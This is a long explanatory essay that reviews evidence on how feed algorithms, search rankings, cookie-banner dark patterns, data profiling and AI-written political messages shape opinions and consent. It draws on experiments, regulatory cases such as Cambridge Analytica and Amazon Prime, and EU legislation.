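Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans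 considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

The study found no change in party loyalty or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Both estimates were precise and close to zero, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

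Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political attitudes. This half of the study had about three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

To compare the two feeds, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first hundred posts in each. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, while those from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. The algorithmic feed also favoured posts that were already popular, with an average of over 13,000 likes per post, compared with fewer than 2,800 in the chronological feed.

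The study can't show that Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, or anyone else intended these effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he owned it. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that place and year happened to be conservative. The shift in opinion would then be a by-product of competition for attention. That fits the published formula, which has no term for ideology. The same weights might push users to the left on a platform where left-wing posts drew more replies.

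### Why turning it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. Those who switched to it began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts appear in either feed. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already have followed such accounts before the study began. Moving that person to a chronological feed reorders the posts and removes those from accounts they don't follow, but they still see posts from the activists they do follow.

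The researchers tested this by comparing the chronological feeds of both groups, even though people on the algorithm were not using theirs. They found that the algorithm had changed these feeds, which it does not rank. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent, in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had never switched. The researchers had found no such difference before the experiment.

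This is good evidence that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm after it is switched off, but weaker evidence that those accounts explain the change in opinion. The experiment randomised which feed people saw but not whom they followed. People who switched to the algorithm were only 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow any conservative account, so many of those whose views changed may have been responding simply to what the feed showed them.

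Users who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than the other group to begin with. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who chose to turn off the algorithm may react unusually when a researcher turns it back on.

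### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X study, the leading evidence on feeds and politics was a null result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

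Two other experiments in the same project also found no detectable change in people's political opinions. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the amount of political news they saw. The other reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

These findings agree with the half of the X study that turned the algorithm off. The Facebook experiment had no group that switched the algorithm on, because its participants were already used to it. It therefore can't show whether the feed had shaped their opinions in earlier years. Facebook users mostly follow friends and family, so they might also have started following fewer activists than X users did. The choice of outcome matters too, because the X study found no effect on polarisation or party loyalty, and its effects appeared on questions about recent events, where people's opinions are probably less settled.

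In 2024 *Science*, which had published the Facebook paper, ran a critical letter by Bagchi and colleagues titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election, during the experiment, and the critics calculated that these had cut views of untrustworthy news by roughly a quarter. The control group was therefore using an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, so the paper does not show that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. The experimenters stood by their results, and their paper had already warned that another version of the algorithm might have produced different ones.

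The criticism applies most directly to the findings about what people saw. It weakens the null result on attitudes less, since the two feeds still differed a great deal and opinions did not diverge, but it does limit that result to one unusual autumn. Working with the platform let the researchers study tens of thousands of people, but the company controlled the system and could change it during the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues avoided relying on X, but they had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X too could have changed its ranking without telling them.

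Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer another comparison. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation, and a 2020 experiment in which it may have lowered support for Trump, though that effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that quitting has political effects because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. That is plausible, but quitting also frees up time and removes friends' posts, adverts and arguments, so these experiments provide little evidence about ranking in particular.

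### Experiments that change the order directly

Comparing whole feeds doesn't show which of their many differences mattered. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) varied only the ranking of posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted the X feeds of about 1,250 consenting users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified the posts, and the extension moved them up for some users and down for others.

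After ten days, people who saw less of this material felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about two degrees colder. The researchers compare the shift to roughly three years of change in the American population. Neither the 2020 experiment nor the X study found a change in these feelings. A likely reason is that For You mixes many changes together, some of which may cancel out, while the extension targeted the kind of post most likely to affect how people feel about their opponents. The result shows that a ranking system could change those feelings if someone designed it to, but not that X has done so. The researchers measured the effect while people were still using the altered feed or had only just stopped.

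Search engines present a similar problem because people tend to click on the first few results and may take a high position as a sign of quality. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about the candidates. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw the pages favouring the rival first.

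The biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 per cent or more, and in some versions participants showed no awareness of the bias. To hide it, the researchers placed one page favouring the other candidate near the top. The percentage measures growth in the favoured candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100 counts as 20 per cent, even though only ten people changed their preference. Most of the American participants were also reading about an Australian election, on which they had few prior opinions. The effect was smaller in India, where the researchers recruited real voters during a real campaign.

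The same team replicated the result in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), finding a shift of 39 per cent in a new online experiment, compared with 37.1 per cent in the comparable earlier one. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, however, Draws and colleagues (2021) found that the order of search results made no difference to how much people's attitudes changed. They had given people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of results in more or less biased orders. Their further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they opened. If so, ranking matters when it determines what people read, and being first has little persuasive effect of its own.

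In all of these experiments, the researchers introduced the bias. The results are evidence of what a dishonest search engine might achieve with voters who know little and look nowhere else, not of how Google behaves. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's actual results have found little evidence that it confines people to one political side.

In the most notorious experiment of this kind, which studied emotions rather than politics, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The system randomly withheld a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. The researchers then counted the emotional words in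 what these users wrote.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the shift in the X study. It was statistically significant because the sample was enormous. Counting positive words is also a crude way to measure mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter across hundreds of millions of users, which is true of the total effect, though each person's experience barely changed.

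### What these effects leave open

In most of these studies, researchers randomly assigned people to different feeds, so if the groups' opinions then diverged, the feed was the cause. This supports the first step of the argument about manufactured consent, that ranking can change opinions, for at least one large platform and one period. It doesn't show that the influence was hidden, which is the second step.

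Whether X's steering is hidden depends on what people would need to discover. Users of For You could see the tab's name and switch to the other tab with a tap. Since August 2026, anyone can also read the ranking system's weights. Social Media Today quotes the company as aiming to let people find out "why they see particular content", and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, describes a new tool that lets users download data on how the ranking system has treated their account and posts.

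But reading the code would not reveal the conservative slant, because it comes from how the weights interact with what people post and how others respond. The data on those responses is not public. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly criticized an earlier release for giving no information about the training data. Gauthier and colleagues detected the slant by classifying more than half a million posts from hundreds of users' feeds. An ordinary user couldn't easily do that, so the ranking's political direction was hidden in practice, even though its existence was public, whether or not people noticed it.

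A measured shift also doesn't show that anything was wrong with how it came about. A post about Ukraine may have changed a reader's mind with a false story, a fair argument or a true fact that was new to the reader, and the survey index would record the same shift in each case. Newspapers and friends change opinions too. There is also no neutral feed to compare against. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, which is probably one reason why news organisations did so well in it. The X study shows that one feed left people more conservative than the other, but it does not show which of them distorted their views.

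Influencing people's opinions is also different from obtaining their consent. Nobody in these studies agreed to a policy by reading a feed, and Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, not votes. A slightly more favorable view of the Kremlin becomes part of a political mandate only if it later affects how someone votes or what a government believes the public will tolerate.

Facebook's mood experiment is the clearest case of invalid consent here, though it had one of the smallest effects. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent to the research. After a public outcry, *PNAS*, the journal that published the paper, expressed concern that the data collection might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. That objection would be just as strong if the altered feeds had not changed what anyone wrote.

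## How interfaces obtain a click of agreement

Clicking "Accept all" on a cookie banner permits a website, and often hundreds of advertising companies, to track the visitor. Reading a feed involves no such agreement, so cookie banners are the most literal case of manufactured consent. They are also the easiest to test, because a researcher can move a button and count how many people accept.

### What counts as a yes in European law

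Two European laws apply to cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads tracking cookies on someone's device, and the GDPR defines what consent is. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Dark Patterns and the Legal Requirements of Consent Banners*, note that the company running the site must be able to prove it obtained consent. For tracking cookies, it cannot rely on the GDPR's other legal grounds instead.

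According to the GDPR's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not consent, so a site cannot treat continued browsing as agreement. Under the regulation, a site that collects data for several purposes needs consent for all of them, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent might not be freely given if a site refuses access to people unless they agree.

*Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) points out that the GDPR contains very little guidance on the interface through which people exercise their rights. A visitor can therefore perform the "clear affirmative act" that the law requires mainly because of where a designer put the button for declining.

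### A banner, piece by piece

Suppose someone opens a news site on a phone and a box covers the lower half of the screen. It has a bright blue "Accept all" button and the words "Manage options" in grey, but no button for refusing. Tapping the grey words opens a list of purposes, each already switched on. A reader who turns them all off and saves the settings then gets an "Are you sure?" message.

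Leaving the reject button off the first page has a large effect on consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested eight designs on 40 participants. Gray and colleagues report that consent rose by 22 percentage points when "Reject all" was moved from the first page to at least two clicks away. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the much larger experiment by Farronato and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

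A consent option that is already switched on makes agreement the result of doing nothing. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three experiments on a German-language shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019, showing different notices in rotation to more than 80,000 visitors. Some notices listed purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box ticked, while others left the boxes empty. The ticks strongly affected what people accepted. With empty boxes, fewer than one visitor in a thousand actively agreed to third-party cookies. The rest did not necessarily object, since ticking boxes takes effort and a person who ignores a notice has expressed no view.

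Colour affects consent even when both answers are one click away. Utz and colleagues also found that highlighting "Accept" increased acceptance compared with a banner whose "Accept" and "Decline" buttons looked identical. In Machuletz and Böhme's study of 150 students in Germany and Austria, participants consented significantly more when the banner had a highlighted "Select all" button. Many of those students said afterwards that they regretted their choice, which is better evidence than the click rate alone that the choice didn't match their wishes.

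Copenhagen Business School's *Data privacy* describes a Danish field test that varied the banner on a public website and recorded 1,493 interactions with it. The researchers concluded that design can affect both whether people make a choice and which choice they make, and that these two effects should be judged differently. Encouraging people to make a choice, whatever it is, may help them, as it might with organ donation. Steering them towards a particular answer needs more justification, especially when that answer benefits whoever designed the banner.

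Soe and colleagues give TV2, a Norwegian broadcaster, as an example of repeated prompting. Readers who opted out of tracking got a message explaining that advertising paid for the content and asking them to reconsider. None of these experiments isolated the effect of asking again, but arithmetic shows why a site might do it. Suppose a reader refuses 80 per cent of the time, independently on each visit, and the site stores a yes but not a no. The chance that she has refused every time after *n* prompts is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33 per cent after five, so she will probably have agreed by then.

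According to a survey of the field cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), many of these experiments have small samples, and people have seen so many banners without a real choice that they click "accept" from habit. Habit could make a design look harmless, because people accept whatever the layout, or exaggerate the effect of moving a familiar button.

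### Mild and aggressive pressure

People may click through a cookie banner because they see no harm from tracking. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether similar designs work when money is involved. They gave about two thousand American adults a survey on privacy, then told them they now had an identity-theft protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. The plan did not exist, but participants had no reason to know that.

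The control group could accept or decline straight away, and 11.3 per cent accepted. In the mild version, the choice was between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who tried to decline had to give a reason. In that group, 25.8 per cent accepted. In the aggressive version, people who kept declining also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft, with a timer that stopped them from skipping ahead. Acceptance in that group was 41.9 per cent.

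The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one mostly didn't, so a company that wants to keep its customers may do better with the mild one. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. Raising the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 made no detectable difference to how many people accepted, which is hard to explain if they were weighing up the offer. A second experiment tested the techniques separately, and hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse were among the most effective.

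### What the extra clicks reveal

Suppose 50 out of 100 visitors accept when "Reject all" is next to "Accept all", and 72 accept when refusing takes several clicks. The 50 is invented, but the 22-point increase comes from Nouwens and colleagues. The example also assumes that hiding "Reject all" never makes someone refuse who would otherwise have accepted.

| Visitors | Reject button beside accept | Reject option hidden |
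|---|---|---|
| 50 | Accept | Accept |
| 22 | Reject | Accept |
| 28 | Reject | Reject |

Of the 72 people who accept on the second banner, 22 (31 per cent) would have refused on the first. Their clicks are hard to describe as a wish to be tracked. But they may not have objected strongly either, since they would refuse if it took one click but not if it took three. Some may have no opinion and press whatever is easiest.

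The other 50 include people who like relevant advertisements, people who don't care and people who press the coloured button without reading anything, so they aren't necessarily keen on tracking. The 28 who refuse both times are the only group whose preference is fairly clear, because they made the effort to refuse.

The company's 72 records of consent are identical, and unless it also shows the first version, it can't know that 22 of them depend on the design. Each yes is evidence that refusing seemed like too much trouble, which is a weak basis for letting other companies track someone across the web.

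The same calculation gives a starker result for the identity-theft plan. If 11.3 per cent of people would have accepted it anyway, the design produced about 73 per cent of the acceptances in the aggressive group.

### What audits have found

In August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect, Utz and colleagues examined a thousand consent notices from popular sites across the European Union. Only 3.2 per cent had both accept and decline buttons, while 68 per cent had only a button to confirm and 27.8 per cent offered no option. The design of 57.4 per cent steered visitors towards accepting. Nouwens and colleagues later checked 680 notices on popular British sites and found that only 80 had three basic features: explicit consent, a refusal as easy as acceptance, and no boxes ticked in advance.

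Soe and colleagues checked consent notices by hand, which let them look for tricks that software misses. In July 2019 they collected notices from 300 news outlets and magazines in 42 countries, and judged that every one used at least one dark pattern. The most common were obstruction, such as putting the refusal on another page behind a vague link, and visual designs that favoured one answer. When they returned in April 2020, three sites had no dark patterns and 16 had removed the notice. Finding dark patterns in all 300 notices suggests that the definition was broad, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not know what the designers intended. But they had chosen news outlets partly because they expected them to have a reputation to protect.

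Many websites that offer a reject button still steer people towards accepting. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of Germany's 500 leading websites, in which 86 per cent of those with a reject option used visual design to encourage people to accept.

Recent audits have also found that refusing cookies often does not stop tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an earlier study of 97,000 EU websites, in which 65.4 per cent of the sites with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had refused. In 2019, Matte and colleagues crawled 28,257 European sites and found only 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had opted out. The two results are compatible because Matte's team examined consent records, while the study of 97,000 sites examined cookies, and a site can record a refusal correctly but still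 track the visitor.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built software that clicks through cookie banners and compares the cookies present when the page loads and after accepting, refusing or closing the banner. They ran it on 14,000 sites in Europe, the United States and the global top rankings. Many sites set cookies before visitors answered or after they refused, and many made consent difficult to withdraw. Sites that obstructed withdrawal set 25 per cent more cookies on average.

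Singh and colleagues count 19 dark patterns, some more serious than others. One is the lack of a plain-language definition of cookies on the first page, though they concede that the law does not explicitly require one in all cases. Another is charging people to refuse. The German magazine site hoerzu.de asked for €4, and visitors who did not pay could be profiled by 207 other companies. Publishers defend the arrangement as a clear choice between paying money and handing over data. Regulators object that consent is not freely given if people must pay to refuse. The publishers have a point about clarity, since such a banner makes the choice more visible than a grey link does, but a fee is a much bigger obstacle to refusing than two extra clicks.

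### Whether the click is consent

A site that sets tracking cookies before the visitor answers, or after the visitor refuses, does not have consent. It is harder to judge whether consent is valid when an informed visitor clicks a blue "accept" button but would have refused if both buttons had been grey.

In *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011), the philosopher Jason Hanna considers people who would agree to something under one description but refuse it under another that is equally informative. He argues that their agreement cannot settle whether it is permissible to go ahead, because there is no more reason to act on their yes than on the no they would have given under the other description. His argument would invalidate the consent of the 22 people in the middle row of the table, but not that of the other 50. The company cannot tell the two groups apart, so it would have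 to discard all 72 answers or change the banner.

The obvious reply is that every interface frames the choice. One button has to come first, the text has to use some words rather than others, and a box has to start either ticked or empty. The results from the German shopping site support this reply. Many users agreed when the boxes were already ticked and almost none did when they were empty, and neither figure measures what users really wanted. If dependence on layout invalidates consent, it also invalidates most refusals and many purchases and survey answers.

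This is a good objection to the idea that consent must be free of all framing, but it does not excuse a hidden reject button. A designer has to put the buttons in some order but does not have to put one of them two pages away. Two buttons of the same size and colour, with comparable wording, still frame the choice slightly, but they make both answers equally easy to give. Leaving boxes unticked also makes legal sense because tracking requires permission. A person who ignores the notice has given none, so the default should be no tracking.

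A more sceptical view is that better buttons would not solve the problem. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time. Too many organisations collect data, and the harm often comes later, when someone combines pieces of data that were harmless separately. Even if the banner on hoerzu.de made refusing as easy as accepting, a visitor could not assess 207 companies before reading the television listings, so her choice would be voluntary but uninformed.

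Solove's argument is persuasive about advertising networks but less so about simpler requests. Most people can understand a request to count a site's visitors or remember their language. Honest design also still matters, because a person who cannot evaluate 207 companies may sensibly refuse them all, and needs a button to do so. But for the most complicated tracking, his argument suggests that the law should limit what companies may do with the data instead of relying on a click to make it acceptable.

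### What regulators have done

Regulators have fined companies over consent banners under existing privacy law. Singh and colleagues cite penalties of $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act then added a general ban on online platforms designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions.

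Article 25 mostly does not apply to cookie banners, even though it sounds as if lawmakers wrote it for them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 covers only online platforms, not ordinary news sites or shops. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's main consumer protection directive already covers, including obtaining consent to process personal data.

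In the largest US case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and of making it hard to cancel. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, to stop labelling it "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and to make cancelling as simple as signing up.

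The Amazon case was easier to bring than one about cookies would be, because an unwanted subscription shows up on a bank statement. The FTC could identify customers who had paid for a subscription they hardly used and refund them. Someone who accepted tracking because of a badly placed button can't show a comparable loss and may never learn what happened to the data.

The European Commission proposed a broader ban in its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 uses wording similar to Article 25's but, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would come with a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances, which the Commission could add to without new legislation. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that a draft named ten, including fake notifications and free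 trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list but object that it covers only digital practices, even though the Act also governs shops and doorstep sellers. The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

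The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal the Commission made in November 2025, might have removed the need for most banners. It would have let people set their preferences once in their browser, which would send them to every site automatically, and required websites to obey them. This would also have partly met Solove's objection by replacing hundreds of hurried decisions with a single considered one, though it would not have helped anyone understand what the 207 companies do.

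The member states removed that idea from their negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) had reported in June that the Council planned to delete it after intensive lobbying. In September, 19 digital-rights groups used the slogan "Kill the cookie banner" to ask lawmakers to keep the Commission's plan, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

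The Council kept some smaller improvements. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that sites would have to let people refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months, rather than the six the Commission had wanted. The Council's text also lists six purposes that need no consent, including security, a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being read. Tracking people across websites would still require consent.

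One-click refusal addresses the design that produced the 22-point difference. The waiting period would help less. The reader who refuses 80 per cent of the time would see three prompts in her first year instead of one on every visit, but she would still have a 49 per cent chance of agreeing to at least one of them. None of this is close to becoming law. Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027. Under the Council's text, member states would have two years from the law's entry into force to put the cookie rules into national law.

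## Profiling and targeted messages

A person who accepts tracking lets companies record what she reads, watches and buys. Advertisers mostly use these records to find likely customers. Some also claim to work out what kind of person she is, or how she feels that day, and to word their messages to suit. Sending different messages to different people based on data about them is called microtargeting.

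### From a "like" to an advertisement

In an experiment reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) advertised a British beauty retailer to about three million women on Facebook, following most of the steps a company would take.

1. Collect traces. The researchers had a database of Facebook users who had taken a personality test and shared their "likes", the pages they had publicly approved of.
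2. Infer a trait. For each page, they averaged the test scores of the people who liked it. Fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and fans of "Stargate" introverted.
3. Choose the message. Designers made five adverts for each personality type, and Facebook showed them to women who liked at least one page on the relevant list.
4. Measure the response, in this case clicks and purchases.
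5. Adjust. A company would now move its budget to the adverts that sold best and test new ones against them.

A company can also choose when to send a message. Matz and colleagues expected advertisers to start estimating people's moods from speech, video or phone sensors, and to approach them when they were most receptive.

The second step is less reliable than it sounds. The beauty campaign relied on a single like per person, and fans of its "introverted" pages were on average only 0.2 standard deviations less extraverted than other users. If their scores follow a bell curve of the usual width, about 42 per cent of them are more extraverted than the other users' average. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm can judge a person's personality better than her spouse can, but that algorithm used 300 of her likes.

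### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica wanted to do the same with voters. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) describes how the company got the data. In 2014 it began working with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge who had a Facebook app. Americans earned a few dollars for answering survey questions and giving the app access to their profiles. Facebook then allowed some apps to collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered data about 50 to 65 million people through about 250,000 to 270,000 participants. Kogan used the participants' answers to train an algorithm that estimated personality from likes alone. He then applied it to the friends and matched the scores to voter records.

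Half the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then told people it would not download their names or other identifiable information, but it did collect the ID number that leads to a person's profile. In December 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law against deceptive practices, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*. These were serious failures of consent even if the adverts changed no votes, because the participants had agreed on the basis of a false promise and their friends had no dealings with the app.

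Whether the adverts changed votes is a separate question. In its marketing, the company claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data and thought this claim might be exaggerated. The larger datasets it found included 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and Facebook likes for 30 million. The company used mostly freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train the models, and some of its staff doubted their bosses' public claims.

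The ICO could not establish which of Kogan's data went into any particular campaign, and it did not measure the effect on voters. It also found that the company took no part in Britain's Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, though academic articles still link the two. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that received the ICO's findings complained that the findings were too narrow and left out reports that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. This is a fair criticism of the inquiry's scope, but it is not evidence that personality profiles swung an election.

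### Facebook and the insecure teenagers

In 2017 *The Australian* reported on an internal Facebook document about young people's moods. *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*, published in The Conversation, reports that the document drew on data from 6.4 million people and claimed to identify when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called *The Australian*'s article misleading. It said that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target adverts. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

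Facebook's denial has looked weaker since Senator Charles Grassley (2025) published messages between its employees. Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Its deputy privacy chief replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025) that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years there and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. Grassley's letter adds her allegation that girls who deleted a selfie were shown adverts for beauty products. In September 2025, senators quoted by Capitol Releases noted that Meta had not disputed the messages' accuracy. Grassley was still asking for a full answer in July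 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*.

The messages are good evidence that executives could not rule out the practice. They don't show how often it happened, and nobody has published figures on whether an advert sells more to a teenager who feels worthless. Many people find the attempt itself objectionable, because a child in that state is badly placed to notice or resist it.

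### What the personality adverts achieved

Matz and colleagues did publish their figures. They ran two more campaigns, for a crossword app and a puzzle game, and reported that matching adverts to personality produced up to 50 per cent more purchases. Their counts give the following results.

| Campaign | Response to matched advert, per 100,000 people reached | Response to other advert | Extra responses | Relative gain |
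|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | 15.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 54% |
| Crossword app (installs) | 661 | 507 | 154 | 30% |
| Puzzle game (installs) | 374 | 324 | 50 | 15% |

The largest relative gain was therefore the smallest effect in absolute terms. The retailer had to reach nearly 19,000 women for each extra buyer, and matching made no difference to how many clicked. But each purchase cost about £8 in advertising with matched adverts and £13 with mismatched ones, which helps explain why companies pay for targeting that changes almost no one's behaviour.

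Even these gains overstate the benefit of matching, because the first two campaigns compared matched adverts with ones designed for the opposite personality. A retailer with no profiles would show everyone its best advert. The introverted beauty adverts sold to 13.6 women per 100,000 across both audiences, so matching added only 1.5 per 100,000, which could be chance. For the crossword app, the advert written for conventional people did better with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching.

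The results may also reflect who saw each advert, because the researchers chose the audiences but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which advert. Facebook auctions each advertising space and favours adverts that it predicts the user will respond to. If one advert appeals to keen shoppers, the system may show it to more of them, and the extra sales will look like the result of better wording. Dean Eckles and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. In the crossword campaign, the four groups ranged from 8,926 to 29,277 people, so Facebook had not shared the adverts out evenly.

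In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common such imbalances are. They examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare one advert with another, and found that 22 per cent of the differences between audiences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests where Meta randomly withheld an advert from some users, the figure was 0.16 per cent.

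Several of these researchers work for Meta, and they defend the imbalance as intentional because advertisers want to know how a campaign will do in practice. That is reasonable for selling products such as lipstick, but it means an ordinary A/B test cannot establish that matching a message to a personality changes minds. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that platforms have little incentive to let outsiders separate the two effects.

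### Tailored political messages

Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning messages to readers. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages that used the reader's demographic and political details moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for messages that used no personal data, and the difference was not statistically significant.

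Later experiments had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that customised messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, put the average gain from personalisation at less than one percentage point. How developers trained and prompted the models mattered much more. The Zurich experiment on Reddit had also found almost no benefit from guessing people's backgrounds. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) described the research as mixed, with tailored messages succeeding in some cases but adding little in other large studies once the generic message was strong.

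Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, in seven small studies with 1,788 participants altogether. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality, though such ratings don't show that the adverts changed anyone's mind.

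Tappin and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable political result for targeting in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested many adverts in advance and gave each type of person the one that had worked best on similar people. On one issue, this beat other strategies by 70 per cent or more. But using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, so a campaign that knew only voters' party might have done as well as one with 5,000 data points.

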